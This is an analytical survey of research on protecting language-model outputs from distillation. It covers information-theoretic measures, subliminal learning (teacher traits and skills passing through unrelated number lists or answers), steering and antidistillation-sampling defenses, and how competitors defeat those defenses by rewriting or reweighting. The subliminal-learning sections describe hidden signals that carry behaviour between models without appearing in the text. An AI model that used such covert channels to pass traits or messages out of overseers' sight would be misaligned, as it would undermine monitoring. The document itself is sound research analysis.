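
Usable information describes an observer who has the text at hand while making the prediction. A model does this when the text is in its prompt. Its weights θ stay fixed, and it computes

p(answer | question, text; θ)

After distillation the text is gone, the question is a new one, and the weights have changed to θ′:

p(new answer | new question; θ′)

The containment condition guarantees a gain only in the first situation. For a similar guarantee to hold for training, S would have to be the set of models that training the student on the collected text can produce. Finzi and colleagues mention in passing that one could define a class of predictors as those a given training procedure can produce. Nobody has proved that this set contains a model that does as well on new questions as a reader who can consult the text.

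A trainer can narrow the gap by having the student answer a range of related questions with the teacher's text in its prompt, then training it to give the same answers without the text. The student can then learn whatever the text contributes to other questions. If the text helps only with the question the customer asked, as a train's departure time does, the student has nothing more general to learn.

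Finzi and colleagues try to measure the part of a dataset that can end up in a model's weights. (Two of them, Marc Finzi and Zico Kolter, also worked on antidistillation sampling.) They consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that makes the following total smallest:

length of P in bits + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Epiplexity is the length of the chosen program, and it measures the structure that an observer with limited time can learn. The other term measures the randomness that this observer still can't predict. A configuration file full of randomly generated access keys has a lot of randomness and almost no epiplexity.

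In practice, epiplexity is estimated as the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss per token falls in a straight line from 4 bits to 2 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits. With random keys, the loss never falls, so the area is zero.

Their experiments show that the total amount of information in the data determines little of what a model learns. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the result of cellular automata, in which a row of 64 cells changes 48 times according to a fixed rule. They used three rules that are about equally short and took the same amount of computation to produce the data. The models learned to predict the patterns from the first rule almost at once, but never learned to predict those from the second. With the third rule, the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the models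 acquired a lot of structure.

In another experiment, they trained some models on chess records that listed the moves and then the final position, and others on records that listed the final position first. Both versions contain the same information in Shannon's sense. The version that began with the final position was harder to predict, but with enough computing power the models learned more structure from it, presumably because they had to work out how the position could have come about. With little computing power, the difference disappeared.

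The chess result is relevant to version 3 because a provider could rearrange a text without removing information and still change what a student learns from it. But the change may work against the provider, since a text that is harder for the student to predict may also teach it more. Finzi and colleagues add that epiplexity measures only how much structure a model takes in, not whether that structure helps with a particular task, such as the one a competitor cares about.

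Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, study a student that trains on a teacher's text, and measure how much the student can take from it. At each step the student proposes many possible texts, and the teacher picks one in such a way that the choices follow the teacher's own probabilities. Someone who has the untrained student can then rebuild the trained one from a list of the teacher's choices. The length of that list is roughly

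Σ KL(teacher ‖ student), summed over all training steps

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that arises because the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. In the earlier example, the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "therefore" 0.3. A student that gives each 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit at this point. About 0.88 bits are unavoidable because the software draws the teacher's word at random. The remaining 0.12 bits are the divergence, the only part that training can remove.

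Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, the divergence is zero and the student learns almost nothing from more text of the same kind, however useful each answer is to the customer who asked for it. Like the data processing inequality, this sets only an upper limit on how much a student can learn. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models trained on web text and images, not on models fine-tuned on answers bought from a provider.

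### Defenses built on conditional mutual information

Two groups have used Shannon's measures to design defenses. Both assume that the competitor sees the teacher's probabilities, or the raw scores used to compute them, and not just text. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that a teacher's probabilities can leak facts the teacher memorized, including facts held out of the student's training data.

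In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) worked with image classifiers and wanted to remove the information that a teacher's probabilities contain about a picture beyond its correct label. They measured this information as the conditional mutual information I(X; Ŷ | Y), where X is the picture, Y its correct label and Ŷ a label drawn from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a classifier sees two photographs of dogs. It gives one 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "wolf", and the other 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". The conditional mutual information is then 0.1 bits, because the probabilities show which dog looks like a wolf and which like a fox. It would be zero if the classifier gave both photographs 0.9 for "dog" and 0.05 each for "wolf" and "fox".

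A competitor can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before training on them, by raising each to a power α and rescaling them so that they sum to one. This can bring out differences that were hard to see. Ye and colleagues therefore train the teacher to minimize

classification loss + λ · (highest value of I(X; Ŷ^α | Y) over the allowed powers α)

where Ŷ^α is a label drawn from the rescaled probabilities, with a separate α for each label, and λ sets the weight of the defense. They call a teacher undistillable if no method of distillation produces a student that beats one trained without the teacher. The student trained without the teacher learns from the correct labels, slightly blurred by a standard technique called label smoothing.

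The experiments covered seven distillation methods and eight pairs of teacher and student. The best distilled student was always less accurate than a student trained without the teacher, by 0.03 to 0.25 percentage points, so the defense removed the benefit of distillation but did the student little harm. Against each of the other defenses tested, at least one method produced a student that beat the baseline, by up to 1.5 points. The defended teachers were also slightly more accurate than ordinary ones, with 78.7% accuracy compared to 77.8% on one set of images.

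This experiment shows that the teacher's probabilities added nothing to the correct labels, which the baseline student already had for every training picture. A competitor with unlabeled pictures could still ask the teacher for labels, and a more accurate teacher supplies better ones. So the experiment doesn't refute version 2, even though the outputs stayed useful and the students gained nothing. Ye and colleagues also write that a formal proof that their models are undistillable "remains an open challenge".

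Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models. In their version X is the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the teacher's list of scores for all tokens. They multiply the scores by a matrix M, which gives Z′ = MZ, and use the data processing inequality to prove that

I(X; Z′ | Y) ≤ I(X; Z | Y)

The proof holds for every matrix, including those that do nothing useful. If M is invertible, anyone who knows it can recover the original scores, and the two sides are equal. The inequality therefore does not show that the defense removes any information. The protection has to come from the way Fang and colleagues train the matrix, which they do by minimizing

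prediction loss + λ · cos(g, g′)

The prediction loss keeps the teacher accurate. The other term uses the cosine between two training steps for a proxy student, g from the original scores and g′ from the altered ones. The cosine is 1 if the steps point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It fell from about 1 to −0.2 during training, so the altered scores pushed the proxy in a rather different direction. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof connecting this term to the mutual information between X and Z, which it is meant to control. Their method in effect makes the scores harder for a particular kind of student to use, which is closer to usable information than to Shannon information.

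Fang and colleagues compared students trained on both correct worked answers and the teacher's scores with students trained on the worked answers alone. The table gives accuracy in percent when the students used the standard method of distillation.

| Test and student | Worked answers only | With original scores | With altered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 3 billion weights | 68.4 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
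| School mathematics, 1.5 billion weights | 58.8 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| Competition mathematics, 3 billion weights | 49.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |

In school mathematics, the larger student kept more than two thirds of its gain, and the smaller one lost all of it. In competition mathematics, the altered scores left the student less accurate than it would have been without them, while the teacher's own accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. A competitor who noticed this would ignore the scores and use the worked answers instead. The defense was also stronger against the proxy students, lowering their results in school mathematics by 8.8 points on average, compared with 4.5 for other students.

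The method requires that the teacher and the student divide text into the same tokens, so Fang and colleagues paired models from the same family. It protects token probabilities, which few providers still offer. Fang and colleagues note that the conditional mutual information reaches its minimum when the probabilities contain no information beyond the correct next token. Distillation is then ordinary training on text, so a competitor could still train on the text even if the defense worked perfectly.

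## Whether people and trained models use the same features of a text

A feature is any property of a text or picture that a reader or model can use to predict something. In a worked solution, the figures, the order of the steps and a habit of writing "wait" are all features. Critics of the claim say that people and student models rely on different features. They may well be right, but that difference would not necessarily help a provider.

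Suppose customers need feature A of a text, and a student model can learn from either A or feature B, which people can't see. Removing B does not stop the student from learning, because the provider has to leave A in the text for its customers. Changing everything a person would notice does not stop it either, because B remains. A feature that only models use therefore normally makes imitation harder to prevent. It helps the provider only if the student learns badly without B, or if the provider can add a false B that makes the student learn the wrong things.

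### Pictures with the wrong labels

The early evidence comes from pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that people see no change, although a classifier now gets it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such alterations can work by changing features that really do predict the label but mean nothing to people. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) the value of a feature in picture x. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

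average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst alteration δ from a permitted set, such as changes too small to notice:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the stricter one is called non-robust. A dog's tail is a robust feature, while a faint pattern across the pixels may be non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a classifier can learn from non-robust features alone. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and picked a new label for each at random. If a photograph of a dog got the label "cat", they altered its pixels slightly until an existing classifier labeled it a cat. People still see a dog, so the label looks wrong to them. A new classifier trained on the altered pictures and their new labels nevertheless recognized 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared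 with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% by guessing. In a harder version, all pictures of one class got the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently matched the wrong label. A classifier trained on this version still recognized 43.7% of the test photographs.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit one model's blind spots and involve no such features. This limits the theory, but the classifiers in the experiment must have learned something general, because they did well on unaltered pictures.

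The same researchers also did the reverse, building a training set that kept only the features used by a classifier hardened against small alterations. An ordinary classifier trained on this set still recognized the original test photographs with good accuracy. So the pictures would still have been useful for training without the invisible features.

Adding false features looked more promising. In 2021 Hanxun Huang and colleagues introduced "unlearnable examples", pictures with faint noise designed to minimize a classifier's training loss. Because the classifier can predict the labels from the noise, its loss falls almost to zero and training has little left to correct. It learns the noise instead of the pictures and does badly on clean ones. Other researchers later undid much of this protection by converting the pictures to grayscale or saving them as compressed files. Artists have used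 related tools, such as Glaze, to stop image generators from imitating their work. In 2025 Robert Hönig and colleagues tested three such tools and got around all of them with simple methods, including ordinary software for enlarging pictures. An artist can't add better protection to a copy somebody has already downloaded, and a provider can't add it to text it has already sold.

### Less room in text

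A defender can slightly change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, which range from 0 to 255, without anyone noticing. Text can't be changed this way, because replacing a token changes a word that the reader sees. Ngo and Chattopadhyay point out that a defense which alters a teacher's token scores can leave the wording fluent, but if the student sees only text, the defense has to change the text itself. A provider could hide invisible characters or odd spacing in an answer, but a competitor can delete these with a few lines of code.

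That leaves choices between wordings that serve the reader equally well, such as "so" and "therefore". If both are equally likely, each choice can carry one bit, so an answer with 50 such choices can carry 50 bits. The reader sees these words but learns nothing from the choice between them, whereas a student model sometimes learns from it.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the name for what happens when a student acquires a trait of its teacher from text that has no apparent connection with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed largely the same procedure:

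1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining continuations, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

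The student sometimes shows the teacher's preference, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In one experiment with wolves, the share of replies that named the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified case, in which teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher acquires its trait in one small training step d, so its weights become θ₀ + d. For a small step, its outputs on any set of prompts then change by about J·d, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student now takes one training step toward matching the teacher's outputs on those prompts. If its loss is the squared difference between the outputs, that step is

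s = η · Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The agreement between the two steps is

⟨s, d⟩ = η · ‖J d‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at a right angle to it. The prompts can be about any subject, as long as the teacher's step changes its outputs on them.

The square appears only because both models have the same J, which is why *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) assumes identical starting weights in its version of the one-step case. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the gap between the outputs is no longer J·d, and the agreement can be positive or negative. If the models belong to different families, their weights don't correspond to each other, and the formula has no meaning. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a competitor that trains its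 own model.

Even when the student and teacher start from the same weights, the theorem covers very little of a real training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the student's later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's once the teacher has moved far from that starting point. The theorem also assumes that the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs directly, while a customer receives only tokens sampled from them.

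Experiments outside the theorem's conditions have given mixed results. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. They trained students under many settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When both models were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median increase among them of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, two families with different designs, 14% passed, with a median increase of 2.5 points. The models were small, and the trait tested was a preference for an animal, which is much simpler than a skill.

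Skills can also pass this way, at least between copies of one model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then collected 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions and removed everything about letters or spelling. Training on these answers improved a student that began as the same base model from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In an earlier run, a control student trained on the base model's answers to the same prompts stayed at 26.6%. In a harder test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained only on sampled tokens learned the format of the answers but could not predict the numbers. The student could partly predict them only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities.

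Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In the wolf experiment, only 12.9% of replies named wolves when Nief and colleagues left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that saves computation by training only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues found the effect with all weights trained, though in a much smaller model.

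A competitor that wants to copy a leading closed model usually can't get the weights that model started from, so hidden signals probably add little to what the competitor learns. But if a company fine-tunes an open model and sells access to the result, a competitor can download the same base model. The letter-counting experiment suggests that the competitor could then gain part of a skill from useful answers that never display it, so the company can't protect the skill by refusing questions about it.

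The company might have an unrelated model reword its answers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrasing the text, or shuffling the numbers within an answer, destroys the hidden signal. Tang and colleagues found a more robust signal in some models. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5–36%. Even if rewording removed the signal, the student could still learn from everything the customer can read.

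### Learning from the form of a trace

Student models also learn from features that people see but may not need. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, examined 17,000 successful reasoning traces and found that most moved through similar stages, from framing the problem to exploring, checking and combining results. Phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" or "What if" marked the turns. They then asked GPT-4o, a model without special training in reasoning, to imitate this pattern. They trained three students on about 18,000 of these imitations and on the same number of real traces from DeepSeek's R1. In a third version, they changed the imitated traces to end in wrong answers, and in a fourth, they gave the students only questions and correct answers, without traces. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 competition mathematics problems.

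| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Ministral, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undistilled baseline) | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Correct answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| Imitated traces with wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Imitated traces with correct answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

The imitations gave the two smaller students about 90% of the gain they got from R1's traces, and the largest student a little over half. This suggests that style is very important, though the experiment doesn't cleanly separate it from content. GPT-4o's own score rose from 75.4% to 81.2% when it followed the imitation prompt, so the prompt also improved its reasoning. The traces with wrong answers contained correct reasoning until near the end. For this reason, Lippmann and Yang say they do not claim that style alone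 improves reasoning.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered content and structure separately. They trained a student with 32 billion weights on 4,618 correct traces, which raised its average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they used the same number of traces with wrong final answers instead, it scored 63.1%. When they replaced 70% of the digits in the correct traces with random ones, producing statements such as "1+1=3", it scored 62.0%. With all digits random, it scored 2.7%. Using wrong answers therefore removed a third of the 9.6-point gain, and replacing 70% of the digits removed nearly half, though the researchers describe such losses as minimal because they are only 3 or 4 points.

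Changes to the order of the reasoning did more harm. The student scored 56.1% after training on traces with all their steps shuffled, and 44.5% when the researchers inserted steps that did not belong. In both cases it would have done better with no training. The researchers had left the final solution below each trace intact, so a customer who read only the solution would have lost nothing. This counts against version 2 of the claim for passive students. But a customer who reads the reasoning also needs the steps in order, and a trainer could have a model try to sort the steps or remove the inserted ones.

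A trace with most of its figures wrong is useless to a person who wants to check a calculation, yet the student trained on such traces kept more than half of its gain. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a seven-billion-weight student improved from 30.71% to 43.77% across several tests after training only on traces that had reached wrong answers. Text can evidently remain useful for training after it stops being useful to readers, which is the opposite of what a provider needs. These results don't rule out text that is useful to readers but not for training, but a provider can't count on student models being more easily confused than people.

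In the most extreme example, *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a trace of the search a standard algorithm had made to find it. A model trained on the correct paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, and one trained on the traces as well solved 79.9%. When the researchers instead paired every training maze with the trace from a different maze, so that the trace had nothing to do with the problem, the resulting model solved 83.3%. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy at first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces rose. They infer that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning.

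The training data for these models still included a correct path for every maze, and the traces were in a rigid code that only superficially resembles a chatbot's reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results when they fine-tuned an existing language model with eight billion weights. The experiment shows that a text can improve a student model for reasons unrelated to what a reader would learn from it. It does not show that the meaning of ordinary traces is irrelevant, and Li's results with random digits suggest that meaning does matter.

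The form of a text can also harm a student model trained on it. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes students that learned to carry out tasks on websites. They completed 41.5% of test tasks after training on full reasoning and 33.6% after training without reasoning. Cutting each passage of reasoning off after 500 characters lowered the rate to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 lowered it to 26.8%. The students may have learned to stop in the middle of a thought, whereas a person could have ignored the broken passages.

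An unfamiliar style can make a text less useful for training a model. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that polished solutions from a stronger model often got higher quality ratings, but that small models could learn less from them than from their own solutions. A LessWrong post, *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, describes how this might happen. Qwen models stopped using their usual format for mathematics after they were trained on a Llama model's outputs. The post suggests that a model trained this way ends up using a style in which it reasons poorly. A provider could try to exploit this to make its model's outputs less useful for training other models.

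### A defense that changes the style

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense takes up Lippmann and Yang's finding. It steers the teacher into one of four styles:

- *Scratchpad* is terse, informal thinking aloud that never turns back.
- *Distractor* begins with a digression on an unrelated subject.
- *Dead-end* first follows a wrong method, then starts again.
- *Jargon* replaces everyday words with obscure technical ones.

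To create a style, the researchers have the teacher solve 200 problems twice, once normally and once with instructions to use the style. They record the teacher's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works, and average the difference between the two sets of answers. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a steering vector v. When a suspected competitor sends a question, the software changes the activations x at two of the teacher's 48 layers:

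new x = x + α · ‖x‖ · v

The strength α is between 0.03 and 0.1, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, so the steering grows with the activations. The software steers only the first 50 to 150 tokens of the answer, after which the teacher continues normally. Steering adds hardly any computation per token. The competitor can't switch it off by asking for plain English, because the change does not depend on the prompt.

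The accuracy of the teacher, Gemma 3 (12 billion weights), changed little. The students were Qwen2.5 (3 billion), Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). On school mathematics, the first three lost 9% to just over 11% in accuracy compared with students trained on ordinary traces. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini lost 10–12% and Llama 3.1 lost 5.7%. Qwen3, the strongest student, lost 6–7%. The *Distractor* style alone lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 32%, even though the teacher was most accurate in that style.

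These results refute version 3 for passive students if the teacher's accuracy adequately measures how useful its text is to a reader, which is doubtful here. When asked how many diapers a father changes in a day, the teacher in *Jargon* style called the children's diaper changes a "diurnal exchange of substrate". A language model graded the altered answers 4.12 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.72 for coherence. The results also do not refute version 2, because they compare the students with students trained on normal traces rather than with the undistilled baseline.

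The researchers also tested a competitor that cleans the traces before training. Rewriting the traces with DIPPER, an older program that replaces words and reorders sentences, did not help the students, but rewriting them with Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) did. The researchers told Qwen2.5 to keep every fact, calculation and step in the original order, remove anything irrelevant and write like "a single careful tutor", without mentioning the four styles. Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that students could easily learn from these rewritten traces. Three of the styles became more learnable than before, which they attribute to the detail in those long traces. Even without cleaning, students did about as well as usual when no more than half of their training answers were in an altered style.

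So the defense appears to block one way of learning from the text and leave another open. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, also found that students trained on traces restated in compressed form kept up to 96% of the accuracy they got from full traces. A competitor doesn't need the teacher's style, either, since Lippmann and Yang got a suitable one from GPT-4o with a single prompt. The competitor can't easily replace the correct answer and the steps that lead to it, and customers who want to follow the solution need those too.

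This is less certain to work against a much stronger teacher. The model that rewrote the traces was slightly larger than the teacher and could probably have solved many of the school problems itself. Although it was instructed not to recompute anything, the students may have learned partly from the rewriting model's own skill. A model that rewrites a proof it can't follow might mistake a necessary step for a digression and drop it.

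## Experiments with outputs altered to hinder a student

Ngo and Chattopadhyay chose four styles and tested how much each hindered students. Antidistillation sampling instead calculates how much each possible next token would hinder a student as the teacher model generates text.

### How antidistillation sampling picks a token

Let θ_P be the weights of the proxy student, which the provider uses as a stand-in for the competitor's model, and let ℓ(θ_P) be the proxy student's loss on a set of problems the provider wants to protect. For this set, Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of their training questions and used the teacher's own traces for them.

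Suppose the teacher has written the text x₁…xₜ, and w is a candidate for the next token. One training step on w would move the proxy's weights to

θ_P⁺ = θ_P + η ∇ ln p(w | x₁…xₜ; θ_P)

where η is a small step size. The harm that w does is the change in the proxy's loss:

Δ(w) = ℓ(θ_P⁺) − ℓ(θ_P)

If Δ(w) is positive, training on w makes the proxy worse at the protected problems. The software could then draw the next token with probabilities proportional to

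exp( ln p(w | x₁…xₜ; θ_T) / τ + λ Δ(w) )

Here θ_T denotes the teacher's weights, and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. The number λ sets the strength of the defense, and when it is zero, the teacher generates text as usual.

This rule is far too slow to use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the software would have to take 100,000 separate training steps, and test the proxy after each one, before it could write a single word. Savani and colleagues get around this with two pieces of mathematics. If the step size shrinks toward zero, then

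Δ(w) / η → ⟨∇ℓ(θ_P), ∇ ln p(w | x₁…xₜ; θ_P)⟩

This is the formula for v, the value of a training step, with the sign reversed and applied to one token. The gradient ∇ℓ is the same for every token, so the software can compute it once in advance. The other gradient differs from token to token.

The same inner product also has another meaning. It is the rate at which ln p(w) changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction ∇ℓ. The software can therefore estimate it as

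Δ̂(w) = [ ln p(w; θ_P + h∇ℓ) − ln p(w; θ_P − h∇ℓ) ] / 2h

where h is a small number such as 0.01, and both probabilities still depend on the text so far. The weights θ_P + h∇ℓ give a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the protected problems, and θ_P − h∇ℓ give a copy that is slightly better. One run of each copy yields the probabilities of all 100,000 tokens. A token counts as harmful if the worse copy finds it more likely than the better copy does.

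Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "therefore" 0.3, with a temperature of 1. If λΔ̂ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "therefore", the software multiplies 0.7 by e^(−0.5) and 0.3 by e^(0.5), then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives 0.46 and 0.54. A word that makes no sense at this point has a tiny probability under the teacher and needs a far larger bonus to appear, but some such words get that bonus when the defense is strong.

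### Results with a passive student

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with seven billion weights, a Qwen model with three billion as the proxy, and a Llama model with three billion as the student. The student came from a different family than the proxy, so the harm had to carry over to a model that was not used to build the defense. For comparison, they also lowered the teacher's accuracy by raising its temperature.

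On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, the ordinary teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. Raising the temperature lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4% and left the student's at about 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, but reduced the student's to as little as 40%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%.

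At a higher strength, with the teacher at 70% accuracy, the student ended up below its undistilled baseline. Raising the temperature did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. During training, the student's loss on the defended traces went down, as it does in any successful run, but its loss on held-out problems went up, so learning the traces well made the student worse at mathematics.

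If accuracy is a fair measure of what readers get, version 3 (equal gain) is false for passive students, because the student lost nine points when the teacher lost one. The result at 70% doesn't refute version 2, because the text also became less useful to readers.

Accuracy may not be a fair measure of how useful these outputs are to a person. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, a 2026 paper that proposes a rival defense, describes traces from antidistillation sampling that switched to another language in the middle of an English problem. In some cases the final answer was correct but the reasoning before it was incoherent.

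### A game between provider and trainer

A real competitor would probably not give a page of nonsense the same weight in training as a clear solution. Allouah and colleagues therefore describe distillation as a game in which the provider moves first and the student's trainer responds. For each question x, the game has three sets of probabilities over the possible answers y:

- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the undefended teacher gives answer y.
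- π_rel(y | x) is the probability that the defended teacher, the one on sale, gives it.
- π_eff(y | x) is the share of the training weight that the trainer puts on it.

As before, v(x, y) is the value of training on an answer, though the game allows any measure of it. The provider and the trainer each have a budget that limits how far they can depart from what they start with:

average KL(π_rel ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

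average KL(π_eff ‖ π_rel) ≤ ρ

The provider's budget ε stands in for reader value. An answer that the undefended teacher would hardly ever give uses up a lot of it. The trainer's budget ρ limits how selective the trainer can be, and a passive student is one with ρ = 0. The trainer can't invent answers, only choose among those the provider released. The provider looks for the π_rel that achieves

min over π_rel [ max over π_eff of the average of v ]

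Allouah and colleagues prove that each side's best response to a fixed opponent has a simple form:

trainer: π_eff is proportional to π_rel · e^(μv)

provider: π_rel is proportional to π_ref · e^(−λv)

The strengths μ and λ depend on the budgets. The provider makes valuable answers rarer, and the trainer gives the remaining ones more weight.

Suppose a question has two correct, equally likely answers, one with a training value of 1 and the other with 0. A defense of strength 1 multiplies the probability of the valuable answer by e^(−1), or 0.37, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.18. After rescaling, the valuable answer has a probability of 0.27 and the other 0.73. The average value for a passive student falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the trainer reweights with strength 1, it multiplies the 0.27 by e, or 2.72, and gets 0.73. The two answers then have equal weight again, and the average value returns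 to 0.5.

The two exponential factors cancel whenever the strengths are equal and both sides use the same v. In this example the provider has used 0.11 of its budget, and the trainer needs only slightly more, 0.12, to undo the change. The trainer may also know v better, because it can measure what helps its own student, while the provider has to estimate this using a proxy.

But reweighting restores only the proportions. Out of 10,000 answers, the undefended teacher would have supplied about 5,000 valuable ones, and the defended teacher supplies about 2,700. A trainer that needs 5,000 different valuable examples therefore has to buy nearly twice as many answers. If a provider could find answers that customers like just as much but that have no training value, it could release only those, and no choice of weights would help. The game can't show whether such answers exist, because the researcher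 chooses v and the budgets.

### Product of experts

Antidistillation sampling approximates the provider's best response when v is the gradient formula. Allouah and colleagues also tried a cheaper measure of value, the gap between the teacher and the proxy:

v(x, y) = ln π_ref(y | x) − ln π_proxy(y | x)

An answer scores high if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does, which suggests that the teacher knows something there that the proxy doesn't. Putting this v into the provider's best response gives

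π_rel is proportional to π_ref^(1−λ) · π_proxy^λ

The defended teacher blends the two models in what Allouah and colleagues call a product of experts. In practice, the software blends their probabilities token by token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives the better one a probability of 0.9 while the proxy gives it 0.3. With λ at 0.65, the setting in the paper's main test on school mathematics, the blend gives it 0.55.

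This defense is based on something close to the claim that any output useful to a human is also usable training data. The blend suppresses the tokens on which the large teacher model outperforms a small one, and customers pay for the large model because of those tokens. As expected, the defense reduces accuracy somewhat, though less than the example suggests, because the two models agree on most tokens.

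Allouah and colleagues used the same kind of teacher, proxy and student as Savani and colleagues. For each teacher, they trained a passive student and an adaptive student that reweighted the traces by their estimated value. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column compares each teacher's text generation time with the undefended teacher's.

| Test and defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time |
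|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, none | 87.2 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| School mathematics, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34.3 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| School mathematics, product of experts | 81.6 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 1.6 |
| Competition mathematics, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0 |
| Competition mathematics, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| Competition mathematics, product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3 |

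In school mathematics, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by about 5 points, the passive student's by 23 and the adaptive student's by only 5. The adaptive student's reweighting made no difference when the teacher was undefended, so its advantage came from undoing the defense. Product of experts, which needs less compute, worked slightly better than antidistillation sampling against the adaptive student, lowering the student's score by 7 points and the teacher's by nearly 6.

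For a passive student, these results again refute version 3. For the adaptive student, the evidence against version 3 is much weaker. In school mathematics, the student and the teacher lost about the same number of points. In competition mathematics, the teacher lost less than the student, but the adaptive student lost only about 2 points, with a statistical uncertainty of about 1 point in its score. The results are easily consistent with version 2, since a student scoring 51.5% has kept most of what it would have learned from undefended text. Allouah and colleagues point out that reweighting is about the simplest method an adaptive trainer can use, so the competitor's real gain could be higher.

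They checked in two ways whether the result was an accident. When they discarded visibly broken traces and trained the passive student on the rest, it gained only 2.6 points with antidistillation sampling and 5.5 with product of experts. The adaptive student still did better by more than 12 points in both cases, so it was doing more than avoiding broken traces. When they replaced the proxy with one half the size, antidistillation sampling at its old strength lowered the teacher's accuracy to 21%, and they had to retune it. After that, the gap between the passive and the adaptive student was about 12 points. A provider would also have to retune the strength each time it changed the proxy.

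A language model rated how well a reader could check each trace. On both tests, product of experts produced more highly rated traces than antidistillation sampling did, and its ratings were closer to those of the undefended teacher. In the examples shown, the blended model drops most of the hesitation and repeated checking but usually keeps the steps of the solution. Some customers may prefer such traces to the undefended teacher's.

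### How the verdict depends on the competitor

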